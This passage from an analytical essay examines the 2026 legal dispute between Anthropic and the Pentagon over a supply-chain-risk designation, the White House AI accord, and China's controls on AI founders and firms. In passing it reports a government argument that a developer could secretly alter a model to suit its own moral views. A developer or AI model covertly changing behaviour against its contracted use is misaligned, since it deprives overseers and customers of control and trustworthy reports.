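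Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. According to the law firm Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026), she read the 2018 law as requiring the same malicious intent as the older one, so neither designation was lawful on her reading. The majority chose the broader reading partly because it thought courts should resolve ambiguity in the government's favour when national security is at stake.

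The different wording of the two laws explains why the courts disagreed about hostile intent, but not why they disagreed about free speech, since both worked from largely the same record. The D.C. Circuit majority held that Anthropic was excluded because it refused a contract term, not because of its public advocacy. That plausibly explains why the Pentagon stopped buying Claude, but it is a poor explanation of why Hegseth told every military contractor to shun the company. That order was at issue in Lin's case but not in the D.C. Circuit's, and by the time she ruled, the government had conceded that it had no basis in law.

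Under the majority's reading of the 2018 law, according to Mondaq, ordinary training, safety guardrails and contractual limits on use can now count as "manipulation" if they risk disrupting something the government needs. Every leading developer trains its models to refuse some requests, so the Pentagon could make a similar case against almost any of them. The Pentagon also didn't give Anthropic the advance notice the law requires, but the court treated this as a harmless error.

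### After the rulings

The exclusion that survived is much narrower than the one Hegseth announced. It covers work for the Pentagon, but other federal agencies may still buy from Anthropic. A company that makes missiles could lose a contract for using Claude to design them, but it may still be able to use Claude in its payroll office. The law firm Steptoe noted on 19 October that the Pentagon still hadn't posted the formal exclusion order needed to apply the ban broadly. The firm also thinks some of the Pentagon's instructions to contractors may go further than the law allows.

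Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit on 13 October to rehear the case. It argued in its petition that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors even without evidence of hostility (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). The government urged the court on 18 November to refuse, arguing that the case raises no legal question of broad significance (Foretek, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*, 2026). Two days later Michael said on television that Anthropic was "definitely" still a supply chain risk, and gave no sign that a settlement was close.

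### Did the pressure work?

The Pentagon wanted Anthropic to drop its two limits, but Anthropic kept them, partly because the Pentagon's own business was worth little to the company. The 2025 agreement paid at most $100 million a year. Anthropic's computing commitments average about $41 billion a year, so a year's payments from the Pentagon would have covered less than one day of them.

The boycott of Anthropic by military contractors was far more dangerous, because the company could have lost its cloud suppliers. But it also had the weakest legal basis of any part of the threat, and Lin suspended it 27 days after Hegseth announced it. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose Anthropic valued its two limits at 20, and would lose 100 from a lasting boycott and 5 from the narrower ban on Pentagon work. If the boycott had a 10% chance of surviving in court and the narrower ban had a 60%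 chance, Anthropic would lose 10 + 3 = 13 on average by refusing. That is less than 20, so it should refuse. If the boycott's chance were 30%, the average loss would be 33, and it should give in. A company that trusts the courts less will therefore give in to threats the courts would have stopped.

The threat may also have lacked an assurance that Anthropic would be spared if it complied. The government told Lin's court that, whatever the contract said, Anthropic could secretly alter a model in advance to suit its own moral views. Lin took this as a concession that accepting the Pentagon's terms wouldn't have spared the company. If Anthropic had expected that in February, it would have had less reason to sign. But the government made this argument months later, and Michael's email of 4 March suggests that signing might have ended the dispute.

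The export-control directive of June 2026, by contrast, got the government early access and other help within 18 days. The directive threatened most of the company's income, and the government asked for things the company could give without abandoning a public principle. The Pentagon had threatened a smaller part of the company's business and demanded something Amodei had already publicly refused. Hegseth's public deadline probably made it even harder for either man to back down.

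More than 100 business customers told Anthropic they had doubts about being associated with it, and one partner with a multi-million-dollar contract replaced Claude with a competitor for work at the Food and Drug Administration. Anthropic forecast that, if all the measures stood, it would lose 50–100% of its revenue from defence-related clients and several billion dollars of its total revenue in 2026. It made these estimates for a lawsuit, and they assumed a boycott that the court then blocked. Adevărul's *Conflictul dintre Pentagon și compania care dezvoltă Claude* reports that Anthropic raised $81.3 billion by listing on the Nasdaq exchange on 19 November. Investors evidently thought the company could manage without the Pentagon's business, though they might have paid more for its shares if it had kept that business.

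The dispute also hurt the US government. While fighting Iran, it had to replace a model that it rated highly and was still using. It lost a case that now limits how it can use the 2010 law. When Anthropic produced Mythos, the government wanted it. Lin noted that officials were talking with the company, which they had called an unacceptable risk, about how to use the model.

The Pentagon may have gained more from its effect on other companies. Trade associations told the court that their members feared being treated the same way, without any findings or process. But that fear can't fully explain why other AI developers complied, since some had accepted Hegseth's terms before he punished anyone.

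Anthropic still had support within the industry. OpenAI took the contract but said publicly that it didn't think Anthropic should get the label. Employees of OpenAI and Google filed briefs supporting Anthropic in their personal capacities, as did former military service secretaries and 149 former judges. But no competitor refused the same terms in February, which would have helped Anthropic most.

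### The White House accord

Four days after the D.C. Circuit's ruling, the government tried a negotiated approach. On 29 September 2026, Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The Associated Press, in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026), reports that it covers internal controls, an outside auditor and a committee of each company's board. The voluntary accord has no legal force, though Trump called it "morally binding".

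The companies got duties they could accept, at a time when some in Congress and the industry wanted binding rules. The government got commitments without having to defend them in court. But a company that breaks the accord faces no set penalty, so it's hard to tell from the signatures which companies mean to keep it. An auditor's report could change that if the public can read it.

The accord also does not resolve the February dispute. Its reported terms concern how companies govern themselves, and none covers how the armed forces may use a model. When Anthropic signed it, the company could still ask for a new hearing against the Pentagon, and the Pentagon kept the label. On 4 October Trump chose Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, to head a new "Super Intelligence Force", according to Gizmodo's *Trump Names National Intelligence Director as New 'Super Intelligence' Czar*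 (2026). Putting an intelligence chief in charge could bring the companies closer to the security agencies, regardless of what the accord requires.

### China: keeping people and companies at home

China's best-known measures have been meant to stop talent and technology from leaving the country, rather than to press a developer to permit a military use. *The Wall Street Journal* reported in early 2025 that Chinese authorities had told leading AI entrepreneurs and researchers to avoid travelling to the United States. Officials worried that they might give away secrets, or that Washington might detain them to gain an advantage in negotiations. The limits on staff at Alibaba, DeepSeek and other private firms had the same aim.

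The clearest case is Manus, a start-up that makes AI agents. Its Chinese founders had moved its headquarters to Singapore, and in December 2025 Meta agreed to buy it, reportedly for more than $2 billion. In January 2026, China's commerce ministry said it would examine whether the deal complied with Chinese rules on technology exports and overseas investment. In March, China barred two of the founders from leaving the country. In April, the National Development and Reform Commission, China's main planning agency, prohibited the purchase and told the parties to undo it.

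Moving a company's headquarters abroad therefore didn't put it out of Beijing's reach, because Beijing could still reach the founders. Stopping founders from travelling is easier than seizing a company, and it is harder to resist because they can't wait for a long appeal. But it also gives future founders a reason to leave before they build anything and to stay away afterwards. This is the hold-up problem again, with founders' freedom to travel at stake as well as their investment.

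The Chinese state also has positions inside companies. In 2021 a state-backed entity took 1% of the main Chinese subsidiary of ByteDance, the company best known for TikTok and one of China's largest AI developers, along with a seat on the subsidiary's board. State investors later took a similar stake in a subsidiary of Alibaba. The government wanted these "golden shares" so it could supervise online content. They aren't evidence of a plan to control AI models, though they could be used for that purpose. Chinese company law also requires firms to provide the conditions for Communist Party organisations to operate within them. A party committee can learn of a dispute early and settle it before the state needs to make a public threat.

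The United States and China differ less in their legal power to block foreign deals than in how they can treat a company or person who resists. China's foreign investment law makes the result of a security review final, so Manus and Meta had little recourse. American law also shields a president's decision to block a foreign takeover from most court review. But the American government can't forbid a founder to go abroad just because it dislikes a sale. Anthropic could also turn to judges able to suspend a presidential order within a month, and it could criticise the president throughout.

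Jack Ma's experience is the closest Chinese parallel to Anthropic's. In October 2020 Ma, the founder of Alibaba, publicly criticised China's financial regulators. Days later the authorities halted what would have been the largest stock market listing in history, that of Ant Group, the payments company he controlled. Regulators cited changes in the rules, so their motive is debatable. Anthropic went ahead with its own record listing while its dispute with the Pentagon was still in court.

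Outsiders have much less evidence about the Chinese cases than about the American dispute, which left a public record that includes private emails from officials contradicting their public claims. Reports on China's travel limits depend heavily on unnamed sources, and the planning agency announced its decision on Manus in about a sentence. Chinese developers may object to state requests without the public learning of it. If a company turned down a request from the Chinese military, both would have good reason to keep quiet.
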